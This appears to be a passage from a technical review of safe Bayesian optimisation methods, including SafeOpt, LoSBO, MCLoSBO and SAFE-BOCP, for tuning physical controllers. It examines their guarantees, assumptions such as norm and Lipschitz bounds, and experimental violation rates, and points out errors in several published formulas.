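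CrashPBO counts complaints about harmless behaviour, such as turning too slowly, as crashes along with real failures. This is convenient for the user, but it means that the crash counts don't measure physical risk and that CrashPBO treats a sluggish ride and a broken wheel as the same kind of evidence.

### When occasional failures are acceptable

At a crash rate of 0.11, a run of 20 independent trials would have about a 90% chance of at least one crash. This is acceptable for the Crazyflie, where a crash delays the experiment by less than a minute. Neither CrashPBO nor Safety-Aware LineCoSpar would be suitable on its own for a patient with a spinal implant, where no failure is acceptable.

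Between these cases, whether a strict safety test is worthwhile depends on what protects the system when the search makes a bad choice. The four-legged robot had a filter that kept working during bad trials, a low top speed and 90 simulated trials before the first real one. If such a protective layer can be trusted to prevent serious harm, the search only has to avoid annoyance and wear, and a strict safety test would waste trials. If the search also tunes the protective layer, as it did here, the allowed range needs to exclude settings that would disable that layer.

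A label or crash report also comes too late to prevent the failure it describes, and it protects only later trials that are similar under the kernel. Both methods therefore suit systems that can tolerate a first failure in each dangerous region.

### Learning the constraint separately

Several related methods keep a separate model of what is allowed. In *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021), the user reports after each trial whether it was feasible, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was better than the best so far. Feasibility covers hard limits, such as a car hitting an obstacle, and satisfaction covers softer ones, such as swerving further than necessary. Dangerous trials are therefore labelled separately from those the user merely dislikes, whereas CrashPBO mixes the two.

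C-GLISp predicts whether a new setting is feasible by averaging the earlier answers (1 for feasible, 0 for infeasible), with much more weight on nearby trials. It then penalises the setting in proportion to its predicted chance of being infeasible and, with a smaller weight, its predicted chance of being unsatisfactory. Until the first infeasible trial, every answer is 1, so C-GLISp predicts that all settings are feasible, even those far from any trial. A Gaussian process would at least show high uncertainty at those distant settings.

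On the hardest of three simulated test problems, C-GLISp's final answer was feasible in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 66 for GLISp, the same method without the extra questions, and 33 for a preference-based Bayesian search. However, GLISp's feasible answers tended to be better. They came within 5% of the optimum in 28 runs, while C-GLISp's never did, because it spent more of its trials looking for other feasible regions. Zhu and colleagues also tuned a controller for a simulated self-driving car in 50 trials, with the first author as the judge, and got a smooth and safe overtaking manoeuvre. They don't guarantee that the method converges, and the trials begin with a batch of random settings chosen without regard to safety.

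A person doesn't need to judge the constraint if an instrument or a program can check it. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025), designers choose between two advertisements at a time while a program predicts how often people would click on each. The search multiplies EUBO's score for a pair by the probability that both advertisements reach a minimum click rate. Because each prediction takes less than a millisecond, the constraint model can learn from 1,000 random designs before the designer sees the first pair.

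Iwai and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, under which a feasible design automatically beats an infeasible one in the same pair. CrashPBO's rule is similar but also compares a failure with all the other successes. On their two-dial problem, the simpler rule did only slightly better than ignoring the constraint and clearly worse than modelling it. In the simulated advertising task, however, their method did no better than the simpler rule without the 1,000 practice designs. Most of the eleven professional designers who tried the full system responded well to it. The problem is one of constrained rather than safe optimisation, because an advertisement that attracts too few clicks does no harm during the search.

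In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) reverse the usual setup by assuming a known goal, such as driving at a given speed, and using people's judgements only to define the constraint, such as what feels safe. Each possible controller has $d$ features, and the constraint is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The search may test unacceptable controllers because it runs in simulation, but its final recommendation must be acceptable with high probability.

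The ACOL algorithm queries only controllers that could still be the best acceptable one. It drops a controller that is clearly unacceptable or that scores lower than a clearly acceptable one. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to $d/C^2$, where $C$ is the distance from the constraint's limit to the controller nearest to it. In a driving simulation with yes-or-no answers, ACOL needed about 100,000 answers with its guarantee intact. A variant with narrower confidence intervals, chosen by trial and error, needed about 1,000, which is still more than a passenger would give about one car. The variant found the right controller every time, but it has no guarantee.

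The same paper compares ACOL with earlier safe methods, adapted so that, after finding an acceptable option, they tried only options already known to be acceptable. The adapted methods got stuck on most of the test problems. On a simple problem with ten options in a row, where they could not get stuck, they needed many more answers than ACOL because the most informative options were unacceptable.

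A separate constraint also remains useful when the task changes. Lindner and colleagues compared it with a penalty, which subtracts points for bad driving from the score for reaching the goal. They then blocked the simulated road with three vehicles. The car with the penalty tried to squeeze between them because the points for speed outweighed the penalty, while the car with the constraint stopped. Safety-Aware LineCoSpar and CrashPBO both represent performance and safety with a single utility, so a user who gave the robot a different job would have to start again with new comparisons and safety reports.

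## Safety violations when SafeOpt is run in practice, and repairs

SafeOpt's safety proof needs a confidence factor β large enough for the intervals to contain the true function at every setting throughout the run. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used such a factor. They list experiments with β fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and infer that the original SafeOpt tests also relied on some shortcut. In a 2026 review of 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation, Stenger and colleagues found that most practical applications of safe search still used a constant such as 2 or 3.

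Using a constant β gives up SafeOpt's safety guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues set out to measure how often a search with β = 2 violates the safety constraints.

### What happens with β fixed at 2

They first tested the intervals alone. They generated 100 random functions of one variable on [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of 10, using a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the function over the whole range. The interval failed to do so for an average of 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets (standard deviation 3,882).

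That standard deviation is close to the maximum possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this mean, which is about 4,450 and occurs only if the interval either always holds or always fails for each function. So for most functions the interval must have either nearly always held or nearly always failed. A user has only one function and can't tell which kind it is.

The design probably contributed to this split. As the paper describes it, all the readings were taken between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2. Far from any reading, with a prior variance of 1, the model's interval for the function's value is also −2 to 2, and a function with a norm of 10 can go well beyond that. Most of these misses wouldn't lead to an unsafe trial, because SafeOpt rarely certifies a setting whose lower bound is near −2. A miss leads to one only where the function is below the threshold and the model's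 lower bound is still high enough to certify the setting.

Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself. They took one function of the same kind, set the threshold 0.2 standard deviations below its average value, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. In 2,862 of 10,000 runs from random safe starting points, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting.

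This function was the worst of the 100. Across all 100, 3.95% of runs had a violation. That rate would be tolerable for a robot that can fall without damage. But if patients' responses resembled these functions, a clinic would harm about one patient in 25, and some patients would face a risk several times higher.

### A confidence factor that a computer can evaluate

The first repair is to compute β properly. The standard formula of Chowdhury and Gopalan contains the maximum information gain $\gamma_t$, the most that any $t$ readings could reveal, which is hard to calculate. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that depends only on the settings the search has actually tried:

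$$\beta_t = B + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \lambda^{-1}K_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $B$ is again the upper bound on the RKHS norm, $\sigma$ describes the real noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the model, and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the tried settings. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information these readings provide, so the formula uses the information actually gained instead of the worst case. A computer can evaluate it almost instantly for a few dozen trials.

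The formula follows from results in a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, so it was available before SafeOpt. (The main equation in the 2024 paper lacks a square root around the determinant, as the calculation below it shows. The slip only makes the intervals wider.)

The formula also works with a small $\lambda$, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets $\lambda$ slightly above 1. Under their theorem, the lower bound in the one-dial example from the beginning rose above zero only after three readings of 0.8 at the same setting. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, $\sigma = 0.05$, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the new formula gives $\beta = 4.46$ after a single reading. The lower bound at the tried setting is then 0.58, and the search can move out to about $x = 0.07$, compared with 0.15 when $\beta$ is fixed at 2.

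Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this factor Real-β-SafeOpt. They tested it with $\delta = 0.01$ on the function that had caused 2,862 failures, and it failed in none of 10,000 runs. But they gave it the function's true norm as $B$, which nobody would know outside a simulation.

### Nobody knows how to bound the norm

The user has to supply $B$ before the first trial. The RKHS norm has several mathematical expressions. For many kernels, for example, it is a kind of energy that weights a function's rapid oscillations more heavily than its slow ones. Fiedler and colleagues examined these expressions and found none that an engineer could use to turn knowledge of a machine into a numerical upper bound on the norm.

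Data can't give an upper bound on the norm either. In the opening example, a function that equals 0.8 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 0.2$ can have a norm as low as 0.82, but it could also dip sharply between the two settings and have a far larger norm. More readings can only raise the smallest norm consistent with the data.

Most other uses of kernels require only that the norm is finite, which may be why researchers paid little attention to its value. In SafeOpt, that value determines which settings the search may try. The table shows the results when Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with different factors on all 100 functions. Performance is the function's true value at the setting the model rated best after 20 trials, scaled so that the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

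| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that did not start | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed with $B = 2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed with $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed with $B = 20$ | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

When $B$ was set to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function tried an unsafe setting, although $\delta = 0.01$ allows only about 100. The share of unsafe runs averaged over all functions is below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately.

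Guessing a high bound is safe, but it can stop the search from exploring. The search "did not start" in 30% of runs with the correct bound and in 68% with a bound twice as large. The paper doesn't define "did not start", but presumably the search could not certify anything beyond its starting points. The one-dial example shows why a larger bound makes this more likely. With $B = 20$, β would be about 23.5, and the lower bound at the setting that had just returned 0.8 would be −0.37. A user who doesn't know how large a typical norm is also can't tell whether a guess of 20 is cautious or reckless.

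SafeOpt can also violate safety constraints when $B$ is correct but the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues tested functions from a Matérn kernel with a model whose length scale was four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These two figures can't both be right, since the worst function's violation rate can't be below the average, but either is far above the 1% that $\delta = 0.01$ allows.

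Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations for the same reason, a badly chosen kernel setting. Many researchers now fix such settings before the search begins, often choosing a rough Matérn kernel with a short length scale. Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to choose these settings for a truly unknown function.

### LoSBO: a safety test without the model

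The second repair takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) requires a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a number $E$ such that no reading is ever wrong by more than $E$. A reading $y$ at the setting $x_t$ then certifies every setting $x$ with

$$y - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h,$$

which means every setting within a distance of $(y - E - h)/L$. For example, suppose a trial returns $y = 0.6$, with $E = 0.1$, $L = 2$ and a threshold of 0. The true value is at least 0.5 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so everything within 0.25 is safe.

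The proof takes one line. If the slope limit and the noise bound are correct, then

$$f(x) \;\ge\; f(x_t) - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\ge\; y - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \;\ge\; h.$$

Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one holds with certainty. It also works if the noise bound varies from one setting to another.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the certified settings, as SafeOpt does, but a bad model can now only waste trials, not compromise safety. Users can therefore change β or refit the length scale during a run, which would be dangerous with SafeOpt.

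Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering false alarms when choosing $E$. If a safe setting's true value is just above the threshold, noise can push the reading below the threshold, and an operator might stop the machine unnecessarily. Doubling $E$ prevents this, because every setting certified from a reading then has a true value at least one noise bound above the threshold. In the example, doubling $E$ would reduce the certified distance from 0.25 to 0.2.

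With this simple test, LoSBO can't average out noise. If the true value is 0.6 and $E = 0.1$, a single reading certifies a distance of between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on the noise. Repeating the trial helps only if the new reading is higher than all the earlier ones. With $E = 0.3$, an unlucky reading would certify nothing new, whereas SafeOpt could narrow its interval by repeating the trial.

LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's convergence guarantee, whose proof relies on the model determining the certified set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter any in their experiments.

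On the 100 functions in the table, LoSBO had no violations, reached a performance of 90.9%, and failed to start in only 0.02% of runs. It beat SafeOpt run with the correct norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to LoSBO's use of β = 2, which is too optimistic for these functions and so makes the search less conservative. That optimism caused SafeOpt's violations but does not affect LoSBO's safety.

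The experiments used an $L$ calculated from the true function and a known noise bound. Under those conditions the proof rules out violations, so the absence of violations isn't independent evidence that LoSBO is safe. Some tests used wrong kernels and length scales, but LoSBO's safety doesn't depend on either. No test used an $L$ that was too low.

### LoSBO without a grid

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO compares settings on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. But its certified set has a simple shape, because each measurement certifies a ball around the setting tried and the set is the union of these balls.

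LoS-GP-UCB uses this shape to search a continuous range. It drops the expanders and potential maximisers and tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound, $\mu + \beta\sigma$. A standard optimiser looks for this setting by searching inside each ball from several starting points. These searches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

This method combines LoSBO's safety test with the Safe-UCB rule, which sometimes got stuck on a local peak in the original SafeOpt tests. On 100 random functions of one variable, it did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, also tried it on standard functions of two, six and ten variables, with 100 trials per run. They call its performance excellent, but the only other method in the tests with six and ten variables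 was random search.

Removing the grid makes the calculation feasible, but the search may still need a huge number of trials. Suppose a measurement can certify as safe only the points within a distance of 0.25. With one parameter that ranges over an interval of length 1, it can certify half the range. With ten such parameters, it can certify at most 2.4 millionths of the volume.

### Is a Lipschitz bound any easier to know?

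Engineers may not know $L$ either. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* makes this objection to LoSBO, and Stenger and colleagues agree that determining $L$ is "not trivial". Methods exist for estimating $L$ from readings, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that those readings would have to come from safe trials.

$L$ is still easier to know than the norm, because with a smooth kernel, anyone with a correct norm bound $B$ for the right kernel can calculate a valid slope bound $L$ from it, but a slope bound alone doesn't give a norm bound. The original SafeOpt requires both, so LoSBO assumes strictly less about the function.

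An engineer can also reason about $L$ directly. If changing a gain by 0.1 never shifts a simulated car's path by more than 5 centimetres, the engineer might take $L$ to be 0.5 metres per unit of gain, then double it to be careful. Fiedler and colleagues name physical knowledge and detailed simulations as possible sources for $L$, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case.

The proof also needs the slope limit $L$ to hold only where the safety function is above the threshold $h$, provided the function is continuous and the range of settings has no gaps. The papers require the limit to hold over the whole range, which seems to exclude a controller whose error grows without limit as it approaches instability. Under the weaker condition, a safety function that starts at a value $v$ above the threshold still takes a distance of at least $(v-h)/L$ to fall to it, however steeply it falls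 after that.

Setting $L$ too low in LoSBO is dangerous. In the example with $y = 0.6$, if the true slope limit were 4 instead of 2, the function could reach zero at a distance of 0.125, but LoSBO would certify everything within 0.25. An unsafe trial might then happen without warning. If the engineer chose $L = 5$ to be careful, each such reading would certify a distance of only 0.1.

The noise bound has a similar problem, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. A user can still choose an $E$ that the noise rarely exceeds and accept a probabilistic guarantee. Only readings that are too high can certify an unsafe setting as safe. If $E$ is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, each reading has a 2.3% chance of being too high by more than $E$, and the chance of at least one such reading in 20 trials is 37%. Raising $E$ to 0.165 keeps that chance below 5% even for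 100 trials.

### Tuning the steering of a car

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) used this approach to tune the controller that steers a self-driving test car along a target path. Each trial was a lap of a test track, which gave one measurement of how closely the car followed the path and one for each safety constraint.

Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own slope limit $L_i$ and noise bound $E_i$. As in SafeOpt-MC, a setting's certificates for the different constraints can come from different trials:

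$$S_t = S_0 \cup \bigcap_i \bigcup_{j<t} \{x : y_{i,j} - E_i - L_i\,d(x_j,x) \ge h_i\}.$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the reading for constraint $i$ in trial $j$. The formula printed in the paper is different and seems to contain a mistake, because it applies the latest reading to every certified setting instead of only to the setting that produced it. With the numbers from the LoSBO example, a reading of 0.6 at $x = 0$ would first certify everything up to 0.25. If the search repeated the trial and got the same reading, the printed formula would extend this to 0.5, and after another identical repeat to 0.75, although only $x = 0$ had been tested. The paper's proof uses each reading only around its own setting, so an implementation should do the same.

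In simulation, MCLoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC. On the real car, where $L$ cannot be computed from the true function, MCLoSBO improved on the starting controller without leaving the track or violating any other constraint. Menn and colleagues describe this as the first use of a LoSBO-type algorithm on a real system.

The guarantee still depends on the slope limits being correct. Menn and colleagues suggest estimating them from a sensitivity analysis or simulation data. If the simulated car reacts less strongly to a change of setting than the real car, the limits will be too low and the proof will no longer apply.

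### Sampling the noise

Some noise doesn't fit either of the usual assumptions. Radar and lidar sensors occasionally return extreme values, and many machines give much noisier readings at some settings than at others. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles such cases by simulating the noise, assuming that a computer can draw values from the same distribution as the real noise. For each trial $t$, the computer draws $m_t$ values and takes the largest absolute value as the noise bound $\bar\epsilon_t$.

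For a single function, the number of draws has to satisfy

$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

A noise bound is bad if the real noise exceeds it with a probability above $\nu$. The computer gets a bad bound only if all $m_t$ of its draws are small, which has a probability of at most $(1-\nu)^{m_t}$. The right-hand sides add up to $\kappa$ over all trials, so the chance of ever getting a bad bound is at most $\kappa$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, as in the paper's experiments, the first trial needs 71 draws and the hundredth needs 158.

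The bounds then enter the confidence factor, which is roughly

$$\beta_t \approx B + \sqrt{\frac{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2}{\lambda}}.$$

The method replaces the usual noise assumption but still needs the norm bound $B$. It derives its slope limit from $B$, so the user doesn't have to supply $L$.

This treatment of noise is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible combination of errors across all the readings. If the noise is normal with variance $\lambda$, the noise term is about 12 after 20 readings. In Real-β-SafeOpt it would be about 5 if the readings had provided 10 units of information.

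The caution also undermines the convergence theorem, which requires $t$ to exceed a large multiple of $\beta_t^2\gamma_t$. If $\beta_t$ grows like $\sqrt t$, then $\beta_t^2$ grows in proportion to $t$, and running the search for longer doesn't bring this condition closer to being met. Tokmak and colleagues nevertheless state that it is eventually met if $\beta_t$ grows no faster than $\sqrt t$, as it did in one of their experiments.

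According to the safety theorem, with confidence $1-\kappa$, a whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$. The proof does not establish this, because it limits the chance of excessive noise to $\nu$ for each reading separately, while the confidence factor depends on all the readings so far. If each of 20 independent readings exceeded its bound with probability 0.1, all 20 bounds would hold in only 12% of runs. The intervals might still hold after a few such misses, because they only require the sum of the squared bounds to be large enough. With normal noise, the sum exceeds this requirement by a wide margin, but with noise more prone to extreme values, a single extreme reading could eliminate that margin.

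In a simulation with heavy-tailed noise that varied between settings, the new method stayed safe and a search with standard intervals did not. The comparison was lopsided because the researchers gave the standard method a noise level of 0.00001, while the real noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11. Any method would struggle if the noise were underestimated that badly, with or without heavy tails. The researchers also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm in 200 trials without a violation.

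### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (April 2026), by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, removes the norm bound as well. The user specifies how to generate random functions. Each is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as bumps centred at different settings, with the weights drawn at random from a distribution the user chooses.

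The computer generates many functions from this recipe. It fits each one to the data by subtracting randomly drawn noise from the real readings and changing the function's weights as little as possible until it passes through the results. The interval at a setting runs from the lowest to the highest value of these functions there. The method doesn't use β, and a setting passes the safety test if all the functions meet the threshold there. The building blocks can include jumps, which the usual kernels can't represent.

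With 1,000 settings, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, a standard theorem requires 21,338 functions. In the paper's example, only 41 of these formed the edge of the band. A refined theorem counts such functions after the fact, so it needed only 674 functions to reach the same level, or 1,877 including those from discarded attempts. Most of the band also became narrower.

Instead of a norm bound, the method assumes that the real function behaves like one more draw from the computer's collection. Srinivas and colleagues also assumed a random draw in their simplest analysis, but this method allows more freedom in the choice of distribution. The researchers behind the method note that their way of fitting functions to data generally differs from a proper Bayesian update, so the assumption covers the fitting step as well as the recipe.

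An engineer who can't specify a norm has to specify a distribution of functions instead. This is probably easier to check, because the engineer can plot 50 draws and reject the distribution if they look nothing like the machine's behaviour. But if the real function varies more sharply than the draws, the intervals will be too narrow, as they are when the length scale is too long.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's in two ways. It holds on average over functions from the recipe, whereas SafeOpt's holds for any function that meets its assumptions. It also covers only one trial at a time. With confidence $1-\kappa$, the next trial is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$, so with $\nu = 0.1$, two violations in 20 trials would be no surprise. Limiting the probability of any violation over 20 trials to 5% would require $\nu = 0.0025$ for each trial and roughly 40 times as many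 functions.

The researchers tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, the rotating-arm device also used in the CrashPBO experiments. They tuned two controller gains from a grid of 10,201 combinations. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its centre position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. All 20 trials were safe, and the pendulum swayed much less with the tuned controller than with the starting one. But even with a failure rate of 14% per trial, all 20 trials would be safe about one time in 20, so this experiment can't confirm that the rate was below the promised 10%.

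## SAFE-BOCP: bounding the share of unsafe trials

The repairs described so far still aim for no unsafe trials, and each needs knowledge that the user may not have, such as a slope limit or a recipe for random functions. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up that aim. With their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, the user chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of trials that may be unsafe. The algorithm keeps violations within that fraction however rough or complicated the safety function is. Over a run of $T$ trials, the promise is

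$$\frac{\text{number of trials with } g(x_t) < h}{T} \le \alpha.$$

The user still has to supply a safe seed, but not the norm bound that SafeOpt requires. Fiedler and colleagues call that requirement "a severe limitation". *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead keeps the high-probability guarantee and estimates the norm from data, deliberately aiming for an overestimate. This must rely on further assumptions, since measurements alone can't give an upper bound on the norm.

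### Online conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to draw an interval around its next prediction. Suppose we have 99 past predictions for cases that we didn't use to fit the model. We sort the 99 errors by size, take the 90th smallest, and extend the interval by that amount on each side of the next prediction. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the 90 smallest, and inside the interval, with probability 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model has larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

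The argument breaks down if new cases differ systematically from old ones, as they do in a search that uses its past readings to pick the next setting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, solved a similar problem for data that change over time by correcting the interval after every outcome. Let $a_t$ be the miss rate for which the method currently draws its interval, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the interval misses and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

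$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers $a_t$, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly. If $a_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so $a_t$ has to rise again. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Because $a_{T+1}$ equals $a_1$ plus $\gamma$ times the difference between the allowed and actual number of misses, that difference can't grow without limit:

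$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(a_1, 1-a_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This holds for any sequence of outcomes. Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. It stayed close to its 90% target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, but a version without the update did not.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream. The average can also take a long time to settle. With $a_1 = 0.1$ and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is about 0.018 after 10,000 outcomes. After 100 outcomes it is 1.81, which is uninformative because a fraction cannot exceed 1. A search with a few dozen trials needs much larger steps for the bound to be useful.

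### How SAFE-BOCP sets the interval

SAFE-BOCP chooses trials in the same way as the Lipschitz-free version of SafeOpt and changes only the confidence factor $\beta$. It keeps a running score $v_t$, which rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - \alpha_{\text{algo}}), \qquad \beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+v_t}{2}\right).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if trial $t$ was unsafe, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula for $\beta_t$ clips scores to the range $[0, 1]$. A score of 0.95 gives $\beta = 1.96$. At a score of 1 or more, $\beta$ is infinite and the search can only repeat the seed, because no other setting passes the safety test. At a score of 0 or less, $\beta$ is 0, and a setting passes even if its probability of being unsafe under the model is 50%.

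*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) introduced curved mappings of this kind, which let an interval widen quickly even though the score moves in fixed-size steps.

The algorithm's internal target is a little stricter than the user's, to make up for the leftover term in the long-run bound:

$$\alpha_{\text{algo}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-v_1}{\eta}\right).$$

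For example, with $T = 50$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $v_1 = 0.125$, the internal target is 0.25, so each unsafe trial adds 0.375 to the score and each safe trial subtracts 0.125.

| Trial | Score before | $\beta$ | Result | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.16 | safe | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | unsafe | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.49 | unsafe | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.15 | unsafe | 1.125 |
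| 5 | 1.125 | infinite | safe (seed) | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | infinite | safe (seed) | 0.875 |

In trial 7 the search may leave the seed again, with $\beta = 1.53$.

A short count shows why the bound holds. Suppose a run has $N$ unsafe trials, the last of them trial $t$. The score before that trial must have been below 1, or the search would have repeated the seed. At that point the score had gone up for $N-1$ unsafe trials, so

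$$v_1 + \eta\big[(N-1) - \alpha_{\text{algo}}(t-1)\big] < 1.$$

Since $t$ is at most $T$, substituting the formula for $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ gives $N < T\alpha$. In the example, the run can have at most 14 unsafe trials.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every $\alpha$ above zero, but this argument holds only if $\alpha_{\text{algo}}$ is at least zero. With $\eta = 2$ and $v_1 = 0$, a target of 1% therefore requires at least 150 trials. In a run of 50, a single unsafe trial would make the rate 2%, and the first trial could be unsafe.

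The count of unsafe trials doesn't use the model, so a much simpler rule has the same guarantee. That rule runs any search, counts the unsafe trials, and repeats the seed for the rest of the run once the allowance is used up. Unlike this rule, SAFE-BOCP becomes more cautious as violations accumulate and can resume exploring after a pause. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two, so it's unclear how much these features help.

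The bound also allows unsafe trials to cluster. The score has no lower limit, so safe trials keep lowering it and leave room for more unsafe ones later. If the first 30 trials in the example were all safe, the score would be −3.625, and the next ten could all be unsafe before the interval widened. The model would learn from those readings, though, which should make such a streak less likely. The guarantee also doesn't cover the setting recommended at the end, which SAFE-BOCP picks from all the settings that pass the safety test at that moment. A user can avoid this risk by accepting only a setting that has already been tried and found safe.

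### With and without noise

The guarantee has two versions. In the deterministic version, which Zhang and colleagues call D-SAFE-BOCP, safety readings are exact and every run meets the target. The safety function can change during the run or depend on the previous trial, as when a strong stimulation leaves a patient sensitive. The guarantee still holds as long as the seed stays safe and every violation shows up in the readings.

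With noisy readings, an unsafe trial can look safe. P-SAFE-BOCP, the probabilistic version, therefore counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading exceeds the threshold by a margin $\omega$. The chance that noise exceeds $\omega$ in a single trial must be at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$. If the noise is independent from trial to trial, all the unsafe trials are counted with probability at least $1-\delta$, and so

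$$\Pr(\text{share of unsafe trials} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For 100 trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and normal noise, the margin is about 3.1 standard deviations.

This version requires an upper bound on how often the noise takes large values. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate one from samples of the noise, but in the same example, keeping the extra chance of failure from this estimate to 5% takes at least 1.35 million samples. A sensor that takes 1,000 independent readings a second could supply them in 23 minutes, but a patient could not provide that many measurements.

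The margin also causes false alarms, even at the seed, so the published proof is wrong to assume that returning to the seed always ends the violations. The guarantee still holds, because false alarms only make the search more cautious, but they may stop the search from exploring. In the synthetic test described below, the seed was 0.946 above the threshold. With a noise variance of 0.1, the margin is about 0.83, so roughly 36% of readings at the seed would count as violations. The internal target was around 5%, so once the search returned to the seed, the score would tend to keep rising and the search would probably stay there.

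### Tests against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two algorithms on functions of one variable. They gave both either the correct kernel or one with a length scale three times too long. With exact safety readings, SafeOpt's confidence factor is its norm bound $B$.

In runs of 20 trials with a target violation rate of 0.1, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials when the kernel was correct and $B$ was large enough, as its theorem predicts. It found a setting with about 83% of the maximum utility, while D-SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5%. When $B$ was too low or the kernel was wrong, SafeOpt's violation rate rose above the target. D-SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target with either kernel and reached about 87.5% of the maximum utility with the wrong one. SafeOpt found even better settings with the wrong kernel, but only by exceeding the target violation rate.

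So when SafeOpt's assumptions held, SAFE-BOCP gained only 1.5 percentage points, even though it was allowed to make unsafe trials. This is partly because the run was short. A target of 0.1 over 20 trials allows at most one violation under the count above, after which the search has to repeat the seed until the end.

The method works better with longer runs and looser targets. In runs of 50 trials with a target of 0.3 and the wrong kernel, D-SAFE-BOCP's average violation rate stayed within the target throughout, and it reached 97.5% of the maximum by trial 20. SafeOpt, whose $B$ was correct only for the right kernel, levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25, when its violation rate was still above 0.3.

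The experiments with noisy readings used 25 trials, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and set SafeOpt's $B$ to ten times the true norm. With the correct kernel, both algorithms met the target and their final utilities differed by at most 5%. With the wrong kernel, P-SAFE-BOCP still met the target at every noise level, but SafeOpt met it only at noise variances of 0.1 or more, because more noise widens its intervals and makes it more cautious.

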